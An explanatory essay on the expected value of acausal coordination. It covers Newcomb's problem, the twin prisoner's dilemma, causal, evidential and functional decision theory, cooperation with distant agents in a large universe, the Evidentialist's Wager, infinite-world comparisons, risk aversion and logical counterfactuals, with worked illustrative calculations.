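# The Expected Value of Acausal Coordination under Unawareness

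## Acausal dependence, expected value and unawareness

Acausal dependence is a link between two agents' choices that does not come from either agent physically influencing the other. Philosophers first studied it in puzzles such as the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, and some have more recently applied it outside them. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason roughly as we do, a choice on Earth may bear on what those agents do, and perhaps that should count when judging which act does the most good. Acausal coordination means acting on such links.

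### Two puzzles

The first puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of oneself. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

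The second is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

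David Lewis showed in 1979 that these are the same problem in different dress, and with these sums even the payoffs match:

| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates, or predictor expected one box | Twin defects, or predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, or take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect, or take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. She defects and takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change which column she is in, and the lower row pays $1,000 more in either column.

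An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she performs it. She cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, because her cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. She takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. She also cooperates and takes one box, because her twin and the predictor's model of her will produce the same decision she does.

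Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one calculator return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other returns for the same sum, although neither affects the other. A faulty calculator or an imperfect model weakens this inference but doesn't eliminate it, so a near-copy can support much of the same inference as an exact copy. EDT and FDT agree in both puzzles. They disagree in cases where an act and an outcome are correlated but nobody is predicting or duplicating anyone's reasoning.

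Philosophers have not settled who is right. The usual complaint against CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality. Some grant that, before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still hold that taking one box is a mistake once the prediction has been made. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, whatever her reasons, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This is unlikely to persuade committed causal theorists, who already accept that one-boxers end up richer. The dispute matters here because nearly all of the case for acausal coordination applies only to people who give some weight to EDT, FDT or a closely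 related theory.

### A universe large enough to hold similar agents

The twin in the next room is hypothetical. The claim that real agents are related to us in a similar way rests mostly on the size of the universe.

*The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2007) argues that if space is infinite and matter is spread fairly evenly throughout it, every person has identical copies elsewhere. The most distant visible objects are about 4 × 10^26 metres away, and space very probably continues beyond them. A region the size of the observable universe can hold only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements of matter. Tegmark counts roughly 10^115 slots, each of which either contains a particle or does not, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements. With infinitely many such regions, every arrangement that has some chance of arising occurs repeatedly. His crude estimate puts the nearest identical copy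 of any given person 10^(10^29) metres away. He expects the true distance to be much smaller, because planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere, which makes people far more likely than they would be if particles were arranged at random.

Acausal dependence requires only agents who would approach one particular kind of choice much as we do, not perfect copies of us. Such agents should appear much sooner than perfect copies would, but nobody can say how much sooner because nobody knows how often intelligent life arises.

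The physical argument assumes that space is infinite and that matter is spread evenly through it. The second assumption looks sound as far as anyone can see, since Tegmark reports no coherent structures larger than about 10^24 metres. The first is harder to establish because space could be finite without having an edge, either by curving back on itself like the surface of a ball or by joining up with itself like a doughnut. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, positive for "open" space and negative for "closed" space. In the simplest models, flat and open space are infinite and closed space is finite.

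Measurements of spatial curvature are close to zero, with some disagreement about the sign. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combined distances from the DESI survey of galaxies and quasars with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It found Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which favours open space by about two sigma, though the team still regards it as consistent with flatness. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) used only exploding stars and expansion rates. Its three main estimates, between 0.22 and 0.33, also favour open space by about two sigma, but their error bars are around a hundred times wider than DESI's, and the estimate from one of the three samples changed sign when the team dropped the nearer stars. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that some earlier analyses of the Planck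 satellite's primary data alone favoured closed space at more than three sigma, while most later probes give no robust evidence of curvature in either direction.

Curvature measurements cannot establish that space is infinite, because their precision is finite and a large enough closed universe would look flat to us. A closed universe could also be very large. If Ω_K were −0.001, its total volume would be roughly a few thousand times that of the part we can observe. That is far too small to expect exact copies of us, but it might be large enough to contain like-minded strangers, provided that intelligent life is not too rare.

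Other physical theories also suggest that the world is very large. Many versions of inflation, a burst of exponential expansion in the early universe, leave behind infinite space or endlessly many separate bubbles of it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Tegmark called the basic infinite-space picture "rather uncontroversial", but that seems too strong for the larger family of ideas. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Inflation was the preferred explanation of the early universe's uniformity and flatness for 50.8%. Only 19.9% thought that selection among many universes explains the values of the physical constants, and 11.0% chose many worlds as the likeliest interpretation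 of quantum mechanics. The respondents were volunteers, and a person can believe in other universes without thinking that they explain the constants, so these figures don't show how many people believe in other universes.

The survey gives a reason for caution about treating the routes as independent. Of the 183 people who chose many worlds, 87 also chose the multiverse answer about the constants, compared with about 36 expected by chance. This suggests that one general attitude drives both opinions among physicists, but it doesn't show whether the truth of one hypothesis depends on the truth of the other.

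It is reasonable to think the universe is far larger than the part we can see, but the claim that it is infinite is an extrapolation from models that fit our observations.

### Three kinds of dependence

The simplest kind is correlation with distant agents, which extends the twin's dilemma to a large universe. Many agents choose between serving only their own values and giving some weight to the values of others. Because they reason alike, one agent's choice is evidence about what the rest choose. An agent is correlated with us if its choice is more or less likely given ours, and neither of us needs to know anything specific about the other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to act partly for the values of correlated agents, because doing so is evidence that they act partly for ours.

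In acausal trade, two agents who cannot communicate each work out what the other wants and whether the other would reciprocate, then act on that prediction. This resembles a Newcomb's problem in which both parties are predictors. Similar reasoning matters less than knowledge of the other agent, so the two may have almost nothing in common as long as each can model the other well enough. This reliance on knowledge is also the weak point, because neither has ever observed the other. Each must base its beliefs about its partner on general reasoning about what sorts of agents exist, and there may be a great many candidates who want incompatible things.

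The remaining kind of dependence arises when an agent is simulated. A predictor might use a rough mental sketch, a page of notes or a detailed computer simulation. If the simulation is good enough to have experiences and deliberate, an agent facing the boxes cannot be sure whether she is the original or the simulation. A simulated agent's choice physically affects the computer that runs her, and through it what the simulator does next. Even a follower of CDT may therefore take one box if she thinks it likely enough that she is the simulation. The link between the original's choice and what the simulator does is still acausal.

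A single case can involve more than one of these, but they carry different risks. A correlated stranger who has never thought about us in particular cannot single us out for a threat, but an agent with a detailed model of us might be able to, and a simulator can do so directly.

### Expected value, uncertainty and unawareness

Whether any of this should change what someone does is usually a question about expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the lights of the person choosing. For an act A and a list of possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on:

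EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

Dominance reasoning can mislead when an act affects the probabilities of the states. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his probability of passing.

Much of the disagreement between the decision theories is about how to read that word. Take Newcomb's problem and let dollars stand for utility. On the evidential reading, the probability of a full box is 99% for someone who takes one box and 1% for someone who takes both. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. On the causal reading, the box is full with some probability q whatever the agent does, so two-boxing is always worth exactly $1,000 more. With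 these payoffs, the evidential reading favors one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Weak links can matter when the stakes are lopsided, which is why people consider agents who resemble us only a little.

All of these sums require that the list of states be complete and that each outcome on it be definite enough to value. Either condition can fail, and the two failures are quite different.

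The familiar case is uncertainty, in which we know the possibilities but not their probabilities. A woman buying a house knows that the roof may fail within ten years, but has no idea how likely that is. She does know what a failed roof is and roughly what a new one costs, so she can try several probabilities and see whether the purchase still makes sense.

Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them too coarsely to evaluate them. Suppose the same buyer has never heard of chancel repair liability, an old duty on some landowners in England and Wales to pay for repairs to the parish church. Nothing on her list represents it, and refining the probabilities on the list won't add it. She may also have written down "the neighbourhood could change", which covers both a new park and a new motorway. She can give that outcome a probability, but it is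 much less clear what value she should give it.

An obvious fix is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that something happens which none of her stated hypotheses describes. This works fairly well for a house, because thousands of other buyers have had unpleasant surprises, and she can estimate from their experience roughly how bad such surprises tend to be. Acausal coordination has no such record, because nobody has observed how a distant agent responded to a choice made here, and on the usual assumptions nobody ever will. She must still assign the catch-all a value as well as a probability, and formal models of unawareness differ on whether it can have a value.

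The missing possibilities may be ordinary by the standards of the subject. Newcomb's problem was first published in 1969, so hardly anyone weighing the consequences of an act before then would have considered acausal links. Someone today might think hard about cooperating with distant agents and never consider that the same links could carry threats. There may be other kinds of dependence that we are as unaware of as a careful person in 1950 was of Newcomb's problem.

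Compared with choosing by causal effects alone, acting on acausal dependence could raise the expected value of one's choices, lower it, or leave it unchanged, either because the gains and losses balance or because the links are too faint to alter any decision. The sign of the difference could also be indeterminate, if some reasonable ways of filling in the probabilities and values favour acting on acausal dependence, others count against it, and we have no grounds for choosing between them. An indeterminate sign is easily confused with no change, but the two respond differently to a small bonus. Adding a dollar to one of two exactly equal options makes it the better choice, whereas if the sign is indeterminate, the extra dollar generally leaves it indeterminate.

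## How evidential decision theory adds up distant agents

The reasoning by which a follower of EDT cooperates with her twin also covers agents she will never meet, however many there are and however faintly they resemble her. On the evidential reading, the expected utility of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) × v(w), summing over all possible worlds w

Here v(w) is the utility of the world w, and P(w | a) is the probability of w given that she does a and given everything else she knows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as choosing the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Each w is a whole world, including distant galaxies, so distant agents affect the sum only if she cares about what happens where they live, and most of what follows applies only to people who do.

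### From one twin to many strangers

The table gives the agent's payoff in each case. The payoffs are smaller than the million-dollar ones, which makes it easier to see how strong the evidence has to be.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the twin's choice matches hers with probability p, whichever choice she makes. Then

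V(cooperate) = 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

V(defect) = 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7, which is about 71%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was only 50.05% because the stakes were far more lopsided. At p = 5/7, her cooperation raises the probability that the twin cooperates from 2/7 to 5/7, a shift of about 43 percentage points. A near-copy could easily meet this threshold, but a stranger in another galaxy almost certainly couldn't.

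When there are more players, a weaker correlation between their choices is enough to justify cooperating. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this sort of cooperation "superrationality". Twenty people who think alike each send in a letter without communicating. A player who sends C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and a player who sends D adds $5 to her own. Everyone gets $38 if all of them cooperate and $5 if all of them defect. Suppose the correlation is weak, so that a player's choice of C raises her probability that each of the others sends C by only δ. By cooperating, she expects to gain 19 × $2 × δ and gives up $5, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if δ exceeds about 13 percentage points. With a thousand players, the threshold falls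 to about a quarter of a percentage point.

Other evidence can eliminate this effect. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker with an almost flawless record of predicting these games tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so by the formula she should defect. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to distant civilisations rather than to people on Earth, whose behaviour we can usually predict better from other evidence than from our own choices. For agents too distant to observe, our own reasoning is some of the little evidence we have.

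### A running example

Suppose an altruist can use a resource to advance either her own values or those of other agents. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where very little remains. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or help create a flourishing society that agents with other values would count as a gain of 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art may live with plenty of art and a lot of misery that she could easily relieve. If each serves the other's values, both get more of what they value than if each served only her own.

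The arithmetic for a whole population needs six quantities. All six values below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | What her values lose when she, or someone who shares them, cooperates | 1 |
| N | Number of correlated agents with other values | 1,000 |
| d | Increase in each of those agents' probability of cooperating, given that she cooperates | 0.1 |
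| b | What her values gain from each of those agents who cooperates | 3 |
| M | Number of correlated agents who share her values | 100 |
| e | Increase in each of those agents' probability of cooperating, given that she cooperates | 0.5 |

The value of cooperating, compared with not cooperating, is

N·d·b − c(1 + M·e) = 1,000 × 0.1 × 3 − 1 × (1 + 100 × 0.5) = 300 − 51 = +249

The M·e term, which is easy to forget, covers the distant agents who share her values. When they cooperate, they devote resources to other agents' values, just as she does, so her values lose their help. If she cooperates, she should expect 100 more strangers to help her values and 50 more like-minded agents to stop helping them. A causal decision theorist counts only her own sacrifice and gets −1.

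The example assumes that all agents face the same choice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden points out that it is often unclear which act by a very different agent corresponds to ours, and works out when two groups in different situations can still reach a deal that benefits both. The example also leaves out threats, simulators and any considerations nobody has thought of yet.

A bigger universe doesn't necessarily favour cooperation, because it contains more agents of both kinds. If N and M both grow by a factor s while everything else stays the same, the sum becomes 250s − 1, so a universe a thousand times larger gives +249,999. But if d were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the original sum would be 30 − 51 = −21, and the universe a thousand times larger would give −20,001. Growth can turn a negative sum positive only when there are so few agents that the altruist's own sacrifice outweighs the net contribution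 from everyone else. With the original ratios, that means fewer than four strangers. Beyond that point, adding agents increases the magnitude of the total without changing its sign.

A low d and a high e are a real possibility. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that we should plausibly expect agents to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

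### Oesterheld's case for positive correlation

Oesterheld's own example calculation is simpler. It has n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated and whose goals are unrelated. Each can produce either b_u units of value for herself or b_other units for each of k agents picked at random. If all n choose to help others, each has a k/n chance of picking any given agent. Each agent can therefore expect to receive n × (k/n) × b_other = k·b_other, so helping is better whenever k·b_other > b_u. With k = 1, an agent should serve somebody else's values whenever she can do so even slightly more efficiently than her own.

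The number of agents cancels out of this result because, with more agents, there are more potential helpers but each is less likely to pick her. The running example avoids this drop in probability by holding b at 3 as the universe grows, which assumes that a larger universe contains more agents with each set of values rather than more sets of values. If new sets of values kept appearing, b would shrink. Oesterheld calls the assumptions of his calculation unrealistic and uses it only to show how much superrationality could matter. The calculation includes no agents who share her values and would give up c, so it can't show that the balance is positive when such agents exist.

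The assumption of perfect correlation with strangers is an obvious weak point. If we are correlated only with near-copies of ourselves, who mostly want what we already want, cooperating with them gains us little. Oesterheld answers that a way of making decisions is compatible with many kinds of minds and almost any values. Two agents could both follow EDT, think about this problem in the same way, and want completely different things. He is tentative about this, since there is no agreed theory of how such correlations work. He also thinks very weak correlations can be enough. Suppose 99.99% of agents aren't correlated with us at all, and our cooperation raises the probability that each of the rest cooperates by only one percentage point. If the rest number a billion, we should still expect ten million more cooperators.

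Correlations might also be negative, so that our cooperation makes it less likely that some agents cooperate. Oesterheld offers an inductive reason to doubt that this is common. Suppose someone thinks that about 0.1% of the agents who have considered the question cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does. She would naturally raise her estimate a little. If that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, she would have to lower it, which seems perverse. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld doubts that evolution produces many of them.

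He adds a mathematical argument that the choices of many agents can't be strongly negatively correlated on average. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so three agents can't all be opposites of one another. More generally, if cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they go together. The variance of the number of cooperators among n agents is the sum of the n individual variances, each at most 1/4, and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Since this variance can't be negative, the average covariance can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For an average agent among 1,001, the covariances with everyone else add up to at least −0.25, but they could add up to as much as +250. Unless we are unusual, then, our choices can count for a lot acausally only if the correlations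 are mostly positive.

This seems a fairly good reason to expect more positive correlation than negative. It is a much weaker reason to expect a positive sum in the running example, because the bound applies to all agents regardless of their values. Positive correlation helps the altruist's values when it is with the N strangers but harms them when it is with the M agents who share those values.

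### The Evidentialist's Wager

Many philosophers would reject these sums because they reject EDT. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends taking both boxes in versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could set up today. In these versions, the predictor uses ordinary statistical patterns and is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box. Neal argues that once we see how the prediction works, taking both boxes is plainly right, and that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is right for much the same reason. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so that even CDT favours one box.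 Distant strangers who think a bit like us resemble the statistical predictor far more than the simulator. On a view like Neal's, the altruist in the running example should therefore stop at −1.

An altruist who finds this convincing may still be uncertain of it. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that she should usually act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. They start with a medical version of Newcomb's problem, again with a 99% reliable predictor, in which one box holds one dose of a life-saving cure and a second holds either ten doses or none. By EDT, taking only the second box saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. By CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only the second.

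Now suppose similar agents elsewhere face similar boxes. They raise the stakes according to EDT, since one agent's choice is evidence about how many lives the others save, but not according to CDT. If she gives EDT a credence of only 1% and weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, one-boxing breaks even when the other agents make the stakes for EDT 11.25 times as large. If her choice makes each of them just 1% more likely to choose the same way, that takes 1,025 agents. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a modest number, given estimates that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

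Weighting the theories is a form of hedging, and they give three reasons to think it rational. Suppose the box that usually holds the certain payoff is empty, while the other may still hold a million dollars. The two options are then equally good under CDT, but taking one box is much better under EDT. Someone with 90% credence in CDT loses nothing by taking one box and may gain a lot, so it seems she should. But if she ought simply to do whatever the true theory recommends, and CDT is true, she has no reason to prefer taking one box.

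Their second reason is that people's intuitions change with the stakes. Leaving behind a stick of gum for likely access to a million doses of a cure seems sensible. When the certain box holds a million doses and the gum is the only extra prize for one-boxing, taking both boxes seems sensible. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. The third reason is that it seems worth paying to learn which theory is right. Suppose the agent could pay $5 to read a book from the distant future that settles the question. With lives at stake, refusing to pay seems reckless, though by either theory it is better to keep the $5 and act.

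None of this quite establishes that she ought to hedge. She needs a rule for weighing the theories, and if she is unsure of that rule, she needs another for weighing the rules, and so on. One candidate is to follow the theory she finds most likely, which would rule out hedging. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major challenge and leave the question open. They conclude only that if she ought to hedge, she should generally do what EDT recommends.

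Hedging also requires comparing stakes across theories. This is notoriously hard for rival moral theories, where it can mean deciding how many broken promises equal one death. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier here, because EDT and CDT differ only over which probabilities to use. An altruist's view of how good it is to save a life doesn't depend on her decision theory, so she can use the same values for both.

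A critic could object that this comparison unfairly favors EDT. Similarly, if we compare average and total utilitarianism by treating them as equal in a world of one person, total utilitarianism nearly always wins in a world of billions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that shared values can also make the stakes higher for CDT. Suppose one box holds $10,000 and the other may hold $20,000. The agent gives her winnings to charity, while an evil twin plays for half the money and gives his to an anti-charity that undoes the same amount of good. Taking both boxes is still $10,000 better by CDT, but taking one box is only $4,800 better by EDT, because the twin's matching choice cancels half the gain.

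The reply shows that EDT doesn't win by definition. But MacAskill and colleagues also believe that cases like the evil twin are rare and that the real world contains enormous numbers of correlated agents. If they are right, EDT will determine the choice in nearly every case where the theories conflict, so the critic's practical complaint still holds. The shared values still seem hard to fault, because no one has proposed a reason why an altruist should care less about a distant life when she changes her decision theory.

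In the running example, EDT gives +249 and CDT gives −1, so hedging favours cooperation once her credence in EDT exceeds 1 in 250, or 0.4%. If d is 0.01, EDT gives −21 and CDT still gives −1, so hedging counts against cooperation whatever her credence in EDT.

The wager therefore magnifies the sum, whether it is positive or negative. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about anti-correlated agents, who tend to take both boxes when we take one. They think such agents are probably in the minority, because there is no special reason to think that we are the odd ones out. But if anti-correlated agents are the large majority, even someone virtually certain of EDT should take both boxes in the medical case. The correlated and anti-correlated agents could cancel out, but MacAskill and colleagues say that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. That is a good reason to doubt that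 the sum is zero, but it doesn't help us work out whether the sum is positive or negative.

Another worry is fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous value dictate what we do. In the universe a thousand times larger, a credence in EDT of 1 in 250,000 is enough to favour cooperation. Oesterheld argues that cooperating with distant agents usually doesn't rely on tiny probabilities of success. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones. Likewise, if we slightly raise the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates, and they choose mostly independently, many more of them will very likely cooperate.

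That is a good answer for someone who already accepts EDT. It doesn't apply to the wager, because EDT is either correct for every agent or for none, so adding agents can't turn a small credence in it into near certainty. The finite wager still looks reasonable at a credence of 1%, which is low for a theory that many specialists take seriously, but at one in a million it looks much more like fanaticism.

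Someone who wants to avoid the wager could try giving EDT no credence. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* defends this response using XOR Blackmail, a puzzle in which an agent who follows EDT pays a blackmailer even though paying prevents nothing. A commenter replied that such a strict standard might rule out every decision theory. Rejecting EDT also would not be enough to avoid the wager. MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument works equally well with FDT in place of EDT, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, notes that some variants of CDT also recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

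### Infinitely many agents

In an infinite universe, N and M may both be infinite. The altruist's gains and losses are then infinite too, and subtracting one from the other gives no defined answer. Ordinary arithmetic also doesn't show that infinitely many agents saving ten lives each is better than infinitely many saving one.

MacAskill and colleagues adopt a proposal by the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which compares worlds within a region around the agent that grows without limit. One world is better than another if it contains more value in every such region beyond a certain size. A later version by Frank Arntzenius compares acts by the expected value in each region. In the running example, the net expected value of cooperating is 250s − 1 in a region with s thousand strangers and s hundred like-minded agents. This is positive for all but the smallest regions, so cooperating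 is better. If d is 0.01 instead, cooperating is worse. In an infinite universe, the comparison therefore depends on the balance of gains and losses in a typical region, as it does in the finite case.

In the infinite version of the wager, the stakes for EDT increase without limit as the region grows, while the stakes for CDT stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that any credence in EDT above zero is enough, so a person who thought EDT had a one in a trillion chance of being right would have to follow it. This removes the main reason for finding the wager reasonable, which was that it relied on a modest credence rather than a tiny one.

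The growing-region rule also conflicts with a principle called Pareto. If two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, then the first is at least as good, and if someone is better off there, it is better. So moving people around without changing anyone's welfare can't make a world better or worse. But if we rearrange the universe so that everyone saved by anti-correlated agents is nearer to the altruist than anyone saved by correlated ones, the growing regions include the people saved by anti-correlated agents first, and the rule favours taking both boxes. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, we must accept that many infinite worlds can't be compared.

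MacAskill and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager. That may well be true, but wanting worlds to be comparable isn't much evidence that they are. If Pareto is right, an evidentialist in an infinite universe may often have no option that is better than the others.

### Risk aversion

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that an altruist who follows EDT can't consistently be risk-averse in moral decisions, at least on plausible assumptions about the universe. If so, she can't consistently accept that cooperating has the higher expected value and still prefer a safer option.

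Suppose she can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more than one life in expectation, but many people would choose the sure rescue. One way to represent their caution is to value an outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved. The sure rescue then has a value of 1, and the gamble has an expected value of about 0.17.

Now suppose a thousand agents face the same choice independently and all choose as she does. If they play safe, they save 1,000 people, which scores about 31.6. If they gamble, they save 1,027 on average. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out across so many attempts, so the expected score is about 31.9. The cautious altruist should now prefer the gamble. Under EDT, her real choice resembles this one because her decision is evidence about what many similar agents do.

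With any finite number of agents, some people will be risk-averse enough to keep preferring the sure rescue. Certain forms of risk aversion never fade however many agents there are, and risk-averse people can still prefer one of two options with exactly equal expected value. Wilkinson therefore relies on infinitely many agents. Using a rule much like the growing-region one, he shows that if the gamble has the higher expected value, infinitely many independent gambles are certain to produce a better world than infinitely many sure rescues. A risk-averse person has no reason to turn down a guaranteed improvement. If the expected values are exactly equal, the running totals keep crossing, so neither world is better.

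The altruist may not be sure that there are infinitely many such agents, but Wilkinson thinks a probability of 0.01 or even 0.001 would suffice, because only a bizarre form of risk aversion would ignore that chance of an infinite gain. Anti-correlated agents don't change the result as long as they are in the minority. The gambles needn't be fully independent either, provided that their outcomes get closer to independent as the distance between them grows. Someone who finds risk neutrality absurd can take this as an argument against EDT.

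The condition about distance seems reasonable for rescues, since whether a rope breaks here has little to do with whether one breaks in another galaxy. It is much less plausible for the terms in the running example, because if agents are correlated mainly with those who share their values, that is probably a fact about reasoning in general and would hold everywhere.

Suppose the altruist thinks that d is equally likely to be 0.1 everywhere or 0.01 everywhere. Cooperating is then worth either +249 or −21, with an expected value of +114. In a universe a thousand times larger, cooperating would be worth either +249,999 or −20,001. Having more agents averages out the luck of individual rescues, but not her uncertainty about d. An evidentialist may therefore have to be risk-neutral about rescues but still be free to be cautious about acausal cooperation itself.

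## How functional decision theory treats the same choice

An evidentialist counts every correlation between her act and the rest of the world. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent counts a correlation only if it exists because something depends on the output of her decision procedure. This restriction makes no difference with an exact twin, but it may make a large difference with distant strangers.

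### The calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares treat all three theories as ways of imagining what the world would be like if the agent did a. She then picks the a that leads to the best imagined world. If V is the utility of the outcome and x is what she has observed, she maximises

EDT: E[V | act = a, x]

CDT: E[V | do(act = a), x]

FDT: E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

Here E means expected value, and F(x) is the output of her decision procedure given input x. Under EDT she updates all her beliefs as if she had just learned that she does a. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting one variable directly and changing only what depends on it. Under CDT that variable is her physical act, and under FDT it is F(x), the answer to a mathematical question.

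In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, a follower of FDT reasons as follows:

1. She identifies the procedure she is using and its input, which here consists of the payoffs and what she knows about her twin.
2. She supposes that the procedure outputs "cooperate" on that input.
3. She carries this supposition to every place where the procedure runs or someone predicts it. She cooperates and so does her twin. Everything else stays as it was.
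4. She works out that this is worth $1,000,000, does the same for "defect", which is worth $1,000, and cooperates.

With an imperfect predictor, the third step gives a probability instead of a certainty. In Newcomb's problem, the expected values are the same as under EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link in the third step subjunctive dependence. In their example, two calculators adding the same numbers are linked this way, even if aliens independently built one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator instead.

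### Choosing whole policies

In a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if she is going to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce payment, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, both CDT and EDT favour keeping the money, since she is already safe. If she reasons this way, the driver will usually detect it and leave her in the desert.

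An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by her earlier beliefs, whatever she has learned since. By her beliefs in the desert, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for a policy of keeping the money. So she pays, even though she is now safe.

A follower of FDT pays too. In the formula, x only identifies which output she is setting, and isn't treated as something she has learned about the world. When she supposes that her procedure outputs "keep the money" in the city, she imagines a world in which the driver probably predicted this and she never reached the city.

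Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent choose a whole policy, with an act for every observation she might make. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in a red room and a green room, and they win only if they press different buttons. If the copy in the red room chooses only what to do there, she has to guess what the procedure outputs in the green room. If she chooses a policy, she can settle on "left if red, right if green". Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to choose policies, and work with single acts only to keep the exposition simple. They believe the difference matters only in problems with several agents, which include acausal coordination.

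### Logical counterfactuals

The main difficulty is in the second step. A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input. If hers outputs "cooperate", then "it outputs defect" is mathematically false, like 6288 + 1048 = 3159. A claim about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true is a logical counterfactual, and there is no agreed account of which logical counterfactuals are correct.

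Ordinary logic can't be used to work out what would happen if FDT recommended two-boxing, because FDT recommends one-boxing and everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, by the reasoning mathematicians use in a proof by contradiction, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either, because someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can't coherently give any positive probability to a sum that those axioms rule out. For this reason, Schwarz doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an existing theorem justifying expected utility carries over to FDT.

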